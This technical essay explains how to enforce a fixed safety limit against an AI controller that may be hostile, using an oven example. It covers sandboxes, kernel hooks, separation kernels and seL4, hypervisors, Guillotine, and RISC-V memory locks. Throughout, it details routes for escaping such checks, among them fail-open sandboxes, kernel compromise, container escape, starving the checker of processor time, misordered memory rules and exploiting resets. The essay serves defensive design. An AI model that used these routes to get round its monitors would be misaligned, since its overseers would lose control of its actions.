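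Moving the checker from Python to Rust showed the risk of relying on tests. The two versions gave identical answers to 1,000 prepared requests, apart from four fields that the developers expected to differ. After deployment, the first full daily comparison found nine differences that the earlier sampled tests had missed, including some in the decisions themselves. The proof also assumes that the client library knows when the safety kernel is unreachable, but it is unclear whether the library would notice this under heavy load.

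### When the checker cannot start

A fail-closed oven stops heating when its checker crashes. The owners lose production, and an attacker who can crash the checker can stop the oven, but the controller cannot use the crash to reach 200 °C. A fail-open system keeps running without the check. Its designers may have a good reason for this, such as keeping a service available, but anyone who can prevent the checker from starting can remove the limit.

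GitLab's sandbox for AI agents fails open by default. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* explains that the sandbox restricts which internet domains an agent's job can contact and which folders it can write to. If the sandbox software is missing, or the job lacks the privileges to create the sandbox, the job runs without it and a warning appears in the job's log. The job can then contact any destination that its host machine can reach, even if an administrator has configured a list of permitted domains.

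An administrator can select "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable" ("flows" are the agents' jobs). A job then fails if the sandbox cannot start, and individual projects cannot turn this requirement off. GitLab warns, however, that the option cannot guarantee isolation when a project supplies its own software image or setup script. The check looks for a command named "srt" inside the job, and such a project controls which program has that name. This is the circular dependence NIST warns against, because the project being restricted supplies the software used to test for the protection. GitLab suggests limiting the job's network traffic from outside, for instance with a firewall on the host machine.

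Landlock can fail open too. In Salaün's example code, a program that finds no Landlock support prints a message and reports success instead of stopping. On an older kernel, the program drops any restrictions the kernel does not support. Salaün recommends this best-effort approach for software that must run on many versions of Linux, where some protection is better than none. If an oven's safety depends on the rule, the launcher should treat missing support as an error and refuse to start the controller.

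Designers also need to decide what happens when the checker works but cannot find a limit. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes a separate service that determines which tools an agent may use. The agent gets no tools if the service has a persistent error while looking up the rules, but it may always use a tool for which nobody has configured a rule. Dobrin and Chmiel's policy program has a similar default, in which an empty list of patterns allows everything on that path, so they treat emptying the list as a privileged operation. An oven's checker should take an empty limit file to mean zero power. Otherwise, deleting a limit of 180 would remove it entirely, while changing it to 200 would only raise it.

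### A rule inside the kernel

A separate checker is of little use if the controller can open the heater's device file, so the operating system must reserve that file for the checker. *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested a kernel hook that does this. Its checker, the rule enforcement module, compares each command with a set of signed rules and can replace a forbidden command with a permitted one, for example by reducing an excessive steering angle to the maximum. In the oven at 176 °C, it could change a request for full power to 80%, which would bring the chamber to 180 °C if the rise is proportional to the power.

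The hook runs whenever a process tries to open a file. If the file is named "secure_ctrl", which is the device that controls the actuators, the hook checks the process's ID. The kernel refuses the request with an error unless the ID belongs to the rule enforcement module. In the test, the hook blocked a process named "malicious_ai" that tried to open the device. Wang and colleagues state that the hook works even against a process with root privileges.

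That is probably too optimistic for the published code. It compares only the file's name, and a root process can ordinarily create a second device file for the same hardware under another name. Checking the device's identity would be safer. Process numbers are also temporary, so if the module crashes, Linux may eventually give its old number to another process, which the hook would then admit. The test shows that the hook can refuse a direct attempt to open the device, but not that every route to the actuators is closed.

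Wang and colleagues also altered the module and its rules on disk. They had configured Linux to verify the signatures of these files before using them, so it did not run the altered module or read the altered rules. In the oven, changing 180 to 200 in a signed file would leave the checker without a readable limit, and it would have to fail closed.

Another of their experiments used the module to correct GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, as it planned routes across simple maps. Without the module, the model succeeded on 90% of the 3 × 3 maps, 70% of the 5 × 5 and 10% of the 7 × 7. With the module rejecting illegal moves and prompting it for new ones, it succeeded on all of them. This is good evidence that a checker can help a model that makes mistakes, but the experiment did not test a model that was trying to get around the checker.

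### What remains if the kernel is lost

Wang and colleagues recognise that their defence against bypassing depends on the operating system. They argue that only the rule enforcement module can reach the actuators as long as the operating system remains intact. To protect it, they use a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that helps verify the software as the machine starts. Each stage of the start-up checks the signature of the next, and altered software does not load.

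This protects against a modified kernel on the disk but does much less against an attack on a genuine kernel that is already running. A kernel with a valid signature can still contain a flaw, and an attacker who exploits it changes the kernel's memory after the signature check has finished. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker with unlimited intelligence who can identify every vulnerability in the system, which makes this gap more serious. Their formal proof does not close the gap because it does not represent the operating system. The proof shows that the module and rules that load are the ones their owners signed, assumes that the module works and that adequate rules exist, and concludes that every command will be acceptable.

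An attacker who controls the kernel (level 4) can therefore still overwrite the checker's memory or write directly to the heater. They can also give the controller the checker's account, remove Landlock's restrictions, or skip the hook.

Some evidence might survive, because the attacker cannot forge signatures made with a key stored elsewhere, and copies of the log on another machine would remain. But a command sent directly to the heater would not appear in the log. The owners would need an independent temperature record to notice that the chamber had reached 200 °C without approval, and neither the log nor the temperature record would have stopped the heating.

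How likely this is depends partly on the controller. Many AI agents run in containers, which give a group of processes its own view of the file system and network but normally share the host's kernel. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026), a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview now saturates its test of breaking out of containers with known weaknesses. A well-configured, fully updated machine should be harder to escape from, but it would be unwise for the owners of an oven run by a capable agent to rely on a shared kernel alone.

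A separate checker protects the 180 °C limit against accidental writes at level 1, because the controller's stray writes cannot reach the checker's memory. It also stops deliberate edits at level 2, as long as the controller's account cannot change the file that holds the limit or replace it through its folder. At level 3, the checker must also withstand hostile messages, and the kernel must block every other route to the heater. At level 4, the attacker controls the kernel and the separation no longer holds. The separation also does not reliably protect against attacks on the hardware or firmware at level 5, or against a technician who moves the sensor at level 6.

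## Virtual machines and separation kernels

A hypervisor can give the controller and the checker separate operating systems, so they no longer depend on the same kernel. The hypervisor runs at a higher privilege level than those operating systems and divides the machine's memory, devices and processor time among their virtual machines. The oven's controller could run on Linux in one virtual machine, and the checker on a small operating system in another. An attacker who took over the Linux kernel would then control everything in the controller's virtual machine, but the 180 °C limit is in the checker's.

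### One memory access, two translations

In a virtual machine, the processor's lookup in the kernel's table gives a location in the memory that the hypervisor presents to the guest, the operating system inside the virtual machine. To get the physical location, the processor then looks up this location in another table, which the hypervisor fills in. Intel calls the hypervisor's tables extended page tables.

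Suppose the processor handles memory in pages of 4,096 bytes and the controller writes to address 5000. That address is byte 904 of page 1, counting both pages and bytes from zero.

1. The processor looks up page 1 in the Linux kernel's table and finds guest page 40.
2. It looks up guest page 40 in the hypervisor's table and finds machine page 1,040, which the controller's virtual machine may write to.
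3. It writes to byte 904 of that page, which is byte 1,040 × 4,096 + 904 = 4,260,744 of the machine's memory.

The limit is in machine page 9,000, which belongs to the checker's virtual machine. An attacker who controls the Linux kernel can change the 40 in the kernel's table to 9,000, but the processor treats the new number as guest page 9,000 and looks it up in the hypervisor's table. If that table has no entry for that page, the processor stops the write and passes control to the hypervisor. If it has one, the entry leads to another of the controller's machine pages. No number in the kernel's table can lead to machine page 9,000, because the hypervisor never maps that page for the controller.

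The attacker cannot edit the hypervisor's table either, because the hypervisor stores it in pages not mapped for any guest. Only code at the hypervisor's privilege level can switch the processor to a different table.

The same mechanism can protect the heater. On many computers, software controls a device by writing to registers that have memory addresses. If the hypervisor maps the heater's registers only for the checker's virtual machine, the Linux kernel cannot switch on the heater, whatever drivers the attacker installs.

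An attacker who controls the Linux kernel could still program a network card to write an incoming packet directly to machine page 9,000. This would bypass both tables and allow a level 5 attack from level 4. To prevent it, the machine needs an IOMMU, a circuit that translates and restricts memory accesses by devices, and the hypervisor must configure it.

### Rushby's separation kernel

A hypervisor that only has to keep two programs apart can be very small. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, proposed a kernel for this purpose after examining secure systems that enforced one policy across a whole machine. Ordinary jobs kept needing exemptions from the policy. A print spooler, for example, ran at the highest security classification so that it could read everyone's files, but the policy prevented it from deleting files with lower classifications after printing them.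 Designers exempted such programs as "trusted processes", but nobody had stated precisely what to prove about a kernel and its trusted processes together.

Rushby suggested starting with a design in which each component has its own computer, connected to the others only by the wires it needs. A separation kernel then reproduces this arrangement on one processor, so that each component's environment is indistinguishable from a computer of its own. In the oven, the separation kernel would keep the controller's memory separate from the checker's and carry messages between them. The checker would enforce the limit, because a separation kernel does not enforce the system's policy. The kernel would contain neither the number 180 nor the comparison.

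Rushby's example was a working kernel built by Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment. It occupied about 5,000 words of memory on a PDP-11/34 minicomputer and gave each component a fixed area of memory and its own devices. Its designers permanently excluded devices that write to memory directly.

To prove that such a kernel works, Rushby had to allow for the permitted channels. The oven's controller must send requests to the checker, so the two are not completely isolated. Suppose the requests pass through a shared message box. The proof alters the system so that the controller writes to one box and the checker reads from another, which cuts the wire between them. If the two are completely isolated in the altered system, the shared box must have been the only channel in the original. Rushby expected some readers to find this argument specious, since it proves something about one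 system and draws a conclusion about another. He defended it on the grounds that the systems differ only in the names of a few objects, so the consequences of the change can be understood completely.

The proof must then show that the altered system isolates its components. Let V(s) be everything the checker can observe when the machine is in state s. If an operation on behalf of the controller takes the machine from state s to state t, the proof requires

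V(t) = V(s)

A kernel that allowed an operation to change the limit from 180 to 200 would fail this condition, because the operation would change what the checker observes. The controller must also observe exactly what it would if a private machine had performed the operation.

Rushby added four conditions for devices and for the order of execution. A device's effect on its own component may depend only on the device's activity and the component's previous state. The device may not affect any other component. Whenever a component's view of the machine is the same, its devices must produce the same outputs and its next operation must be the same. Together, these conditions cover interrupts, which earlier verification methods had left out.

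The conditions apply to a mathematical model of the machine. If a memory chip flips a bit, or a device can do something that the model omits, the proof does not cover the result. The proof also does not cover the checker's decisions, so a separation kernel would deliver an approval even if the checker had compared the wrong numbers.

### What is proved about seL4

The best-known verified kernel of this kind is seL4. As a microkernel, it provides little more than isolation and communication, while device drivers and file systems run as ordinary processes. It can also serve as a hypervisor. It has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions in a mainstream operating system (Heiser, 2026, *seL4*).

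In 2009, seL4's developers completed a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code behaves as its specification requires. Heiser says this took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C. He also says the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, which helps explain why nobody has done the same for a large commercial hypervisor.

Later proofs cover the machine code that the compiler produces and several security properties. The most important property for the oven is integrity, which *The seL4 Microkernel* (Heiser, 2025) defines as the kernel not letting an entity modify data without explicit write access. Programs hold such rights as capabilities, tokens that each name one object and the operations allowed on it. The checker would have a capability for the page containing the limit, and the controller would have one only for sending requests. No sequence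 of system calls from the controller could then change the limit from 180 to 200.

This isolation depends on how the system is configured. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* explains that integrity holds only if isolated components have no write access to each other, so a designer who gave the controller the wrong capability would lose the protection even if the kernel worked correctly.

When seL4 runs a Linux guest, a separate program called a virtual machine monitor emulates whatever the guest needs. Each guest has its own monitor, which runs without special privileges. A guest that takes over its monitor still cannot reach another virtual machine. The program of the seL4 Summit (2026) describes extending the security proofs on 64-bit Arm processors to the virtual CPUs that guests use. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that those proofs are now complete.

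According to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs assume that the hardware, about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. They also assume that any devices with direct access to memory behave properly. An IOMMU could enforce this, but according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, no verified version of the kernel takes one into account. Heiser notes that the proofs apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core. The proofs also leave out timing channels, through which a program can infer another's secrets from how long operations take. This omission matters less for the oven, since its limit is not secret.

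seL4's developers report no functional correctness defects in the verified code since 2009. They have found defects in unverified parts, including support for multiple cores and Intel's virtualisation hardware. Release 17.0.0, in 2026, fixed further problems in code outside the proofs, some of which Anthropic had reported. An owner who runs the checker on an unverified version of seL4 still gets a small kernel, but not the guarantee seL4 is known for.

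### Separation in time

A controller can defeat the checker by keeping it from running, without accessing its memory. Suppose the heater holds its last setting until it receives a new one. The checker approves full power at 170 °C and then gets no processor time for thirty seconds. In that time the chamber reaches 185 °C, although the stored limit is still 180 °C. An expiry time on the approval helps only if the program that enforces it gets to run.

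In the kernel Rushby used as an example, each component ran until it voluntarily gave up the processor, so a controller in an endless loop would have stopped the checker permanently. Rushby treated this as a reliability problem rather than a security problem because the whole system served a single function, but it is also a safety problem for an oven that can overheat.

Giving the checker the highest priority works if the checker needs little processor time. Heiser (2026) describes a control loop that runs every 100 milliseconds and needs 20 milliseconds of processing. If nothing could interrupt the loop during those 20 milliseconds, the computer might lose network packets. He proposes letting a network driver interrupt the loop, but only for 2 microseconds in every 10. The driver then takes at most 20% of the processor's time, which leaves at least 80 milliseconds in every 100 for a loop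 that needs 20.

seL4's mixed-criticality version provides such budgets. Heiser described this version as unverified in March 2026, but the seL4 Foundation has since reported a proof of its functional correctness on RISC-V processors. The proof shows that the kernel follows its specification, which includes the rules for budgets. The designer still has to choose budgets that fit within the available processor time and to know the checker's worst-case running time.

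A checker with its own processor core can still be late. Cores usually share the path to main memory, and often share a cache, which is a small, fast memory for recently used data. If the controller moves large amounts of data, the checker's reads have to wait, and the controller's data may displace the checker's in the shared cache. A hypervisor can reserve part of the cache and a share of the memory traffic for the checker.

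### A neural controller and its monitor under CLARE

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) describe two machines they built with this kind of separation. The hypervisor, CLARE, runs directly on the hardware, partitions the cache and reserves memory bandwidth for each virtual machine. Three of the seven researchers are affiliated with Accelerat, the company that makes CLARE.

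The design has a "rich" domain, which runs the neural network on Linux, and a "safe" domain, which runs the monitor, reads the safety-critical sensors and operates the motors. The network can only propose a command. If the monitor detects danger, it overrides the network or switches to a simple backup controller.

In one experiment, the network balanced a pendulum upright on a rotating arm. The rich domain had three virtual processors and 2 GB of memory, while the safe domain had one virtual processor and 256 MB and ran a small real-time operating system. The monitor ran every 2 milliseconds and the control task every 4. The monitor checked the pendulum's state and also treated a late answer from the network as a fault. When a push sent the pendulum towards instability, the monitor switched controllers and the pendulum recovered.

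In 10,000 samples, a round trip from the safe domain through the neural network and back took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds. The slowest finished only about 24 microseconds before the 4-millisecond deadline, and a slower one could still occur because this maximum was measured, not proven. But the safe domain can keep the pendulum upright without an answer from Linux, which matters more for safety than the narrow margin.

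The other machine was a small rover that drove along a corridor about 20 metres long. Its safe domain measured distances with a laser scanner, and its rich domain also had a camera and internet access. The domains exchanged data through two buffers in shared memory, each writable by only one domain. As the rover approached an obstacle, the safe domain limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second and then to 1, and finally stopped it until a person approved a restart.

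The researchers drove the rover towards a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 metres per second and found that the limits left enough room to stop. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. They also simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands from outside. The safe domain limited the rover's speed near the walls, and the rover finished the course.

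These tests are good evidence that the monitor can handle bad commands, but they provide little evidence about whether CLARE would withstand an attack, because nobody tried to break out of the rich domain. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated attack "might not be a proper cyber-attack".

The rover's safe domain was also much larger than the pendulum's. It ran a stripped-down Ubuntu Linux and ROS2, a widely used collection of robotics software, because the sensors and motors needed existing drivers. It used two processor cores, and the researchers report that ROS2 sometimes behaved unexpectedly. All of that software is part of the rover's trusted computing base. An oven with one sensor and one heater could probably use a design closer to the pendulum's.

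### How small a hypervisor should be

In September, Schneier (2026) reported in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* a tester's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain a modern AI agent with strong hacking skills, because it exposes too much code to attack. Such products have to run almost any operating system, so they emulate disks, displays and other devices. Each emulated device is a program that processes input from the guest, and a flaw in one may let the guest escape. The oven's controller does not need a display or most of the other devices, so a purpose-built hypervisor can omit them.

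Heiser (2026) cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, a system of 20 million lines would have 20,000 to 60,000 bugs, and one of 10,000 lines would have 10 to 30 before any formal verification. Heiser (2025) cites his own group's study of known Linux compromises rated critical, which found that a microkernel design would have eliminated 29% of them and reduced another 55% below critical severity.

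Small size alone does not make a kernel secure. Heiser notes that the commercial microkernel systems QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx have all had critical vulnerabilities. He also reports that in 2021 the US defence research agency DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to take over a drone protected by seL4, and nobody succeeded. The result is encouraging, but the attackers did not have the AI agents of 2026. The case for a small, verified hypervisor rests more on its smaller codebase and its proofs than on any test against such an agent.

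### Guillotine

Even a small hypervisor shares a processor with the software it contains, called its guest. Both leave traces in the processor's caches and in its branch predictors, the circuits that predict what a program will do next. By timing its own operations, a guest can sometimes infer what the hypervisor has been doing. This might reveal the key that the checker uses to sign approvals, though it would not directly change a limit of 180 °C.

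In *Guillotine*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) aim to keep a malicious AI model from learning about its sandbox, since it could use that information to escape. They argue that software cannot hide this information on ordinary processors and propose designing the hardware and the hypervisor together.

In this design, some processor cores run only the model and others run only the hypervisor. Each group has its own memory and caches. No wires connect the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory, so the hypervisor doesn't need address translation tables to protect it. The hypervisor's cores can pause the model's cores, inspect and change their contents, and shut them down. They can also lock the memory rules so that the model cannot add executable code.

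The model has no direct access to devices, including graphics processors. It writes each request into a shared area of memory and sends an interrupt to a hypervisor core, which examines the request and operates the device itself. A circuit limits the rate of these interrupts so the model cannot overload the hypervisor core. Graphics processors usually do most of a model's calculations, so examining every request could add a lot of overhead.

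Guillotine also has physical fail-safes in case the electronic barriers fail. It defines six isolation levels:

| Isolation level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Standard | The model works normally under supervision |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts the model's inputs or outputs, or records more of its activity |
| Severed | The model loses all its connections, but its cores stay on for inspection |
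| Offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect the network and power cables |
| Decapitation | The system damages the cables, so that people must replace them |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the equipment |

The hypervisor's software can only tighten the isolation. The seven administrators can tighten it with three votes or relax it with five, so a model that had persuaded four of them could not loosen its restrictions, and the other three could still tighten them. The hypervisor's cores and the administrators' console also exchange regular signals, and the system fails closed by going offline if either side stops receiving them.

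*Guillotine* is a design proposal, and Mickens and colleagues report no prototype or measurements. The design also relies on a misbehaviour detector that they leave largely unspecified, even though it is part of the trusted computing base. The oven's detector could simply compare a reading with 180. No comparably short rule exists for an AI model that answers questions or writes code, and better isolation does not provide one.

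### Below the guest's kernel

Running the controller in its own virtual machine keeps the protection that a separate process gives at levels 1 to 3. It also protects at level 4 if the limit, the sensor and the heater all belong to the checker's virtual machine. For this to work, the checker must also handle hostile messages safely and get its processor time.

Protection at level 5 is partial. A properly configured IOMMU can stop a network card from overwriting the limit, but an attacker who controls the hypervisor can change the limit from 180 to 200 as easily as a compromised kernel could before. A proof such as seL4's makes that attack much less likely, but it does not cover Rowhammer, an attack in which a program accesses parts of a memory chip so often that bits change in neighbouring parts.

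At level 6, an ordinary hypervisor does not protect against a technician who moves the sensor. Guillotine's voting rules and tamper-evident hardware are meant to stop people whom a model has persuaded to help it, but they would not detect a misplaced sensor.

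## Memory protection enforced by hardware

Processors have several circuits that can block a write to the 180 °C limit, and some work even if an attacker controls the hypervisor. Each checks the write against a rule. They differ mainly in who can change that rule, from the kernel, or even the controller itself, to nobody.

### Page tables

The kernel fills in the memory management unit's page tables and can therefore make any page writable. It needs this power to load programs and share memory between them, so designers cannot simply remove it.

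Page-table permissions apply to a virtual address, not to the physical memory it maps to. Suppose the checker shares the page holding the limit with the controller, so that the controller can read the limit of 180 and use it in planning. The checker's page table allows writes to that physical page, while the controller's allows only reads. An attacker who controls the kernel can add a second, writable entry to the controller's table that maps the same physical page at another address. The controller can then write 200 through the new address, even though the original entry is still read-only.

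### Protection keys

Changing a page-table entry takes a system call, which is slow for a program that often needs to turn access to its own data on and off. Intel's protection keys avoid the call. The Linux kernel documentation's *Memory Protection Keys* explains that four bits in each page-table entry assign the page one of 16 keys. A 32-bit register in the processor has two bits for each key, one that disables all access and one that disables only writing.

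Suppose the memory page that holds the limit has key 5, and the program normally keeps that key's write-disable bit set. A stray write to the page then causes a fault, and the kernel usually ends the program. To make an authorised change, the program clears the bit, writes the new limit and sets the bit again. Each thread has its own copy of the register that holds these bits, so a checker's thread could have permission to write the limit while the controller's thread in the same process does not.

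This stops the indexing error at threat level 1 but not hostile code at level 3, because any code in the process can execute the instruction that changes the register and then store 200.

*ERIM* (2018) describes a way to close this gap by inspecting a program's machine code to make sure that nobody can exploit any instruction that changes the register. Isolating the session keys of the web server NGINX with this method reduced throughput by at most 4.8%. That overhead was up to three times lower than with similar protection built on Intel's virtualisation hardware. However, the inspection must cover all the machine code that the process can run. If an AI agent compiles new code and loads it into the same process, something outside the agent's control must inspect that code before it can run.

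### TrustZone and enclaves

Arm's TrustZone divides a processor into a normal world, which runs the ordinary operating system, and a secure world, which runs a small amount of separate software. Each memory access carries a signal that identifies the world it came from. Circuits on the way to memory reject accesses from the normal world to secure addresses. A compromised Linux kernel in the normal world can change its page tables, but no page-table entry can turn a normal access into a secure one.

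The chip's designers can also assign devices to the secure world. The oven's checker, limit, sensor and heater registers would all belong there, and the controller would send its requests through a special instruction that switches worlds. Only secure-world software could then change the rules. All of that software is in the trusted computing base, and on a shared device it may include programs unrelated to the oven.

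An enclave is a protected region of memory inside an ordinary process. Only code inside the enclave can access that memory, and the processor blocks even the kernel. Intel's SGX is the best-known version. The kernel still controls when the enclave runs and carries its input and output.

An enclave therefore protects the stored limit but does not guarantee that the oven stays within it. A compromised kernel could not raise the limit from 180 °C to 200 °C inside the enclave, but it could report a false temperature of 170 °C or write directly to the heater's registers. To prevent this, the sensor would have to sign its readings, and the heater's own circuit would have to refuse commands without the checker's signature.

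Confidential virtual machines extend the same protection to a whole guest operating system. With AMD's SEV-SNP, the processor records which guest owns each private page and blocks the hypervisor from writing to it. This covers part of level 5. In 2025, several research teams with physical access to servers defeated the protections of Intel's and AMD's enclaves and confidential virtual machines, which puts those attacks at level 6.

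### CHERI

CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, attaches the rule to the pointer. An ordinary pointer is just a number that gives an address. A CHERI pointer, called a capability, also contains the bounds of the memory it covers and a list of permitted operations. A hidden tag bit marks it as genuine. (seL4's capabilities have a similar purpose, but the kernel checks those during system calls, whereas the processor checks CHERI's at every memory access.)

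A program can derive a new capability with tighter bounds or fewer permissions, but can never widen the bounds or add permissions. If an ordinary instruction overwrites part of a capability in memory, the processor clears the tag, and using the result as a pointer causes a fault.

For the oven, the start-up code could give the controller a read-only capability that covers only the four bytes of the limit. Hostile code in the controller could learn the address but could not turn it into a valid pointer. It could still use any capability the controller already held, so if a programmer had left a writable pointer to the limit in the controller's memory, the hostile code could find it and change the limit to 200.

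The broadest capabilities exist when the machine starts, because the start-up code needs access to everything. Designers must make sure the start-up code discards them or passes them only to code that needs them. A conventional kernel usually keeps a capability that covers most of memory, so an attacker at level 4 could change the limit unless the designers had split the kernel into parts with narrower access.

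CHERI's main advantage is its precision. *Area Comparison of CHERIoT and PMP in Ibex* (2025) compares a version of CHERI for small devices with physical memory protection, the usual mechanism on RISC-V processors. Physical memory protection is simpler to build and set up, but it allows at most 64 regions, and configuration mistakes can introduce vulnerabilities.

### A locked page on a RISC-V processor

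RISC-V is an open processor design with up to three main privilege levels. Applications run in user mode, the kernel in supervisor mode and the firmware in machine mode. According to RISC-V International's *Machine-Level ISA, Version 1.13*, only machine-mode code can access the registers that control physical memory protection (PMP). A compromised kernel therefore cannot change the PMP rules. It also cannot bypass them by adding a page-table entry, because the processor checks physical addresses after any translation.

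A PMP entry also has a lock bit, which freezes the entry until the next reset and extends its rule to machine mode. Suppose the limit is at address 0x20000010, and the designer wants to make the surrounding 4 KiB (4,096 bytes), from 0x20000000 to 0x20000FFF, read-only for all code on the processor. The prefix 0x marks a hexadecimal number, in which each digit stands for four bits.

The entry's address register holds both the start and the size of the region. PMP leaves out the last two bits of every address, which is the same as dividing by four:

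0x20000000 ÷ 4 = 0x08000000

A run of ones at the low end gives the size. With n ones, the region has

2^(n + 3) bytes

Since 4,096 is 2^12, the register needs nine ones, which make 0x1FF. The complete value is

0x08000000 + 0x1FF = 0x080001FF

This encoding works only if the region starts at a multiple of its own size, as 0x20000000 does.

The entry's configuration byte is 0x99, or 1001 1001 in binary:

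| Bits | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (L) | 1 | The entry is locked, and its rule also applies in machine mode |
| 6–5 | 00 | Reserved |
| 4–3 (A) | 11 | The address register describes a region whose size is a power of two |
| 2 (X) | 0 | No code may run from the region |
| 1 (W) | 0 | No code may write to the region |
| 0 (R) | 1 | Code may read the region |

Without the lock bit, the byte would be 0x19. The region would still be read-only for the kernel and applications, but machine-mode code could write to it. The difference matters most on small chips that have only machine and user modes, because their whole operating system runs in machine mode.

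### From the store to the fault

With this entry in place, the controller tries to write 200 over 180:

1. The controller executes an instruction that stores the four-byte number 200 at physical address 0x20000010.
2. The processor divides the address by four, which gives 0x08000004. It compares this with the address register, ignoring the nine ones and the zero above them. The remaining bits are the same, so the entry matches. All four bytes are inside the region.
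3. The operation is a store, so the processor looks at the W bit, which is 0. Because the L bit is 1, the refusal applies at every privilege level.
4. The processor raises a store access fault. It records code 7 as the cause, along with the address of the instruction that failed, and some processors also record the address that the instruction tried to write.
5. Control passes to a fault handler in machine mode, unless the firmware has delegated such faults to the kernel. The limit is still 180.

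The handler should switch off the heater first, and then stop or restart the controller. If it only returns, the processor executes the same instruction again and raises the same fault, possibly forever. Meanwhile, a heater that holds its last setting could overheat the chamber.

This protection is suited to defending against the kind of attacker described in *ROLoad-PMP* (2026), who exploits memory errors to read or write any address that the permissions allow, as often as necessary. The paper assumes that nobody can tamper with the PMP registers after the software sets them up, and the lock bit is one way to ensure this.

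PMP locks the number at a physical address, but it does not ensure that the checker reads that address. If the checker runs as an ordinary process, a compromised kernel can change the checker's page table so that it reads another page containing 200. The locked page still contains 180, and no fault occurs. The checker should therefore run in machine mode, or on a processor that does not translate addresses.

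### Why the order of entries matters

A checker in machine mode needs protection for its own memory and for the heater's registers as well as for the limit. The designer could use these entries:

| Entry | Region | Byte | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The limit's page | 0x99 | All code may read it, none may write |
| 1 | The heater's registers | 0x18 | Only machine mode has access |
| 2 | The checker's memory | 0x18 | Only machine mode has access |
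| 3 | All memory | 0x1F | The kernel and controller may read, write and execute |

A real design would also need an entry for the sensor's registers. Entry 3 is necessary because the kernel and applications cannot access an address that no entry matches. It overlaps with the other three entries, and when several entries match an address, the one with the lowest number applies.

If the designer put the all-memory rule in entry 0 and the locked rule in entry 3, a kernel store to the limit would match entry 0 and succeed. The processor would never apply the locked rule, even though the registers would contain its value, 0x99, correctly encoded and locked. RISC-V International's *"Smepmp" Extension for PMP Enhancements* therefore advises placing locked rules before unlocked ones.

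Smepmp adds controls for machine mode, two of which can undermine the example. One is a bypass bit that lets machine-mode code edit locked entries. It is meant for debugging and temporary use during start-up. Leaving it on afterwards gives "a false sense of security", since a few instructions can then remove any rule. If the bypass is off when the firmware locks its first entry, it stays off until the next reset.

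The other control, Machine Mode Lockdown, changes the meaning of the configuration byte. With lockdown on, 0x99 lets machine mode read the page but gives the kernel and applications no access. Making the page read-only for all modes then requires 0x9F. If a designer turned on lockdown without revising the other entries, the machine-mode checker would also lose access to the heater's registers.

### Before the controller starts, and after a reset

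The start-up code must set the locked rule before the controller runs. Otherwise, the controller could store 200 first, and the lock would then preserve 200. A safe sequence is:

1. Keep the heater off and write 180 into the limit's page.
2. Write 0x080001FF to the address register, and only then write 0x99 to the configuration byte. In the opposite order, the lock would freeze whatever address the register already held.
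3. Read both registers back, and refuse to start the controller if either value is wrong.
4. On a processor that translates addresses, execute the instruction that clears old permissions from its caches.
5. Repeat the last three steps on every core, because each has its own PMP registers.
6. Start the controller.

The third step matters because chips differ in what they support. A RISC-V processor may have no PMP entries at all, and a write to a missing feature can leave a zero in the register without causing an error. Microchip's *PMPCFG Bit Fields* describes one set of registers that supports only power-of-two regions and treats the other ways of describing a region as "off". The smallest region these registers support is 4 KiB, so the example would fit exactly, but anything else stored in that page would become read-only too.

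If the start-up code missed one core, code on that core could still write to the protected memory, even if everything else was set up correctly. On a two-core chip, code on the second core could write 200 while the first core blocked every attempt. Reading the first core's registers would not reveal the problem.

Under RISC-V International's specification, a reset removes the lock by clearing the bits that enable and lock each entry, unless the platform's designers choose other starting values. In CVA6, an open-source RISC-V core documented by the OpenHW Foundation, all the entries reset to zero. After such a reset, the limit depends on which code runs first and where that code gets the number 180.

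An attacker could take advantage of this without defeating the lock. If the start-up code copies the limit from a file that the controller can edit, the controller could change the file to 200 and wait for a power cut, or cause a crash that restarts the machine. The start-up code would then follow the correct sequence and lock the wrong number. Both that code and its copy of the limit need protection while the machine is running. (Secure boot can check the code's signature after a reset.)

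Mickens and colleagues apply locking to the supervisor as well as to the AI model it contains. After loading Guillotine's hypervisor, the cores that run it lock their own memory rules so that nobody can add executable code later. The researchers compare this to a mechanism that Apple uses to protect its kernels.

Even a locked PMP entry gives only limited protection against compromised firmware. It blocks a direct store to the limit, but firmware in machine mode could alter the checker or switch on the heater without touching the limit. Under Smepmp's threat model, therefore, machine-mode software may have bugs, but no attacker has taken it over.

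### Read-only memory and fuses

Some chips have read-only memory whose contents the manufacturer fixes during production. If a limit of 180 is part of the chip's physical layout, neither software nor a reset can change it. The access rules can also be permanent. On RISC-V processors, a separate circuit checks whether each physical address supports reading, writing or execution, and designers can hardwire which of these operations an on-chip ROM supports.

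Fuses let the oven's manufacturer choose the number after the chip leaves the factory. On a typical chip, each fuse starts as 0, and programming it changes it permanently to 1. This makes a change from 180 to 200 impossible, because some ones would have to become zeros:

180 = 1011 0100

200 = 1100 1000

But an attacker who can still program the fuses could turn the second bit from the left into a 1. That would give 1111 0100, or 244, which is worse than 200. Many chips therefore let the manufacturer disable further programming of a group of fuses.

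The designer can also store the opposite of each bit in a second group of fuses. For 180, that is 0100 1011. If someone programs another fuse in either group, the same bit will be 1 in both groups, and the checker can refuse to heat. Further programming can't undo the mismatch, because it can't change a 1 back to a 0.

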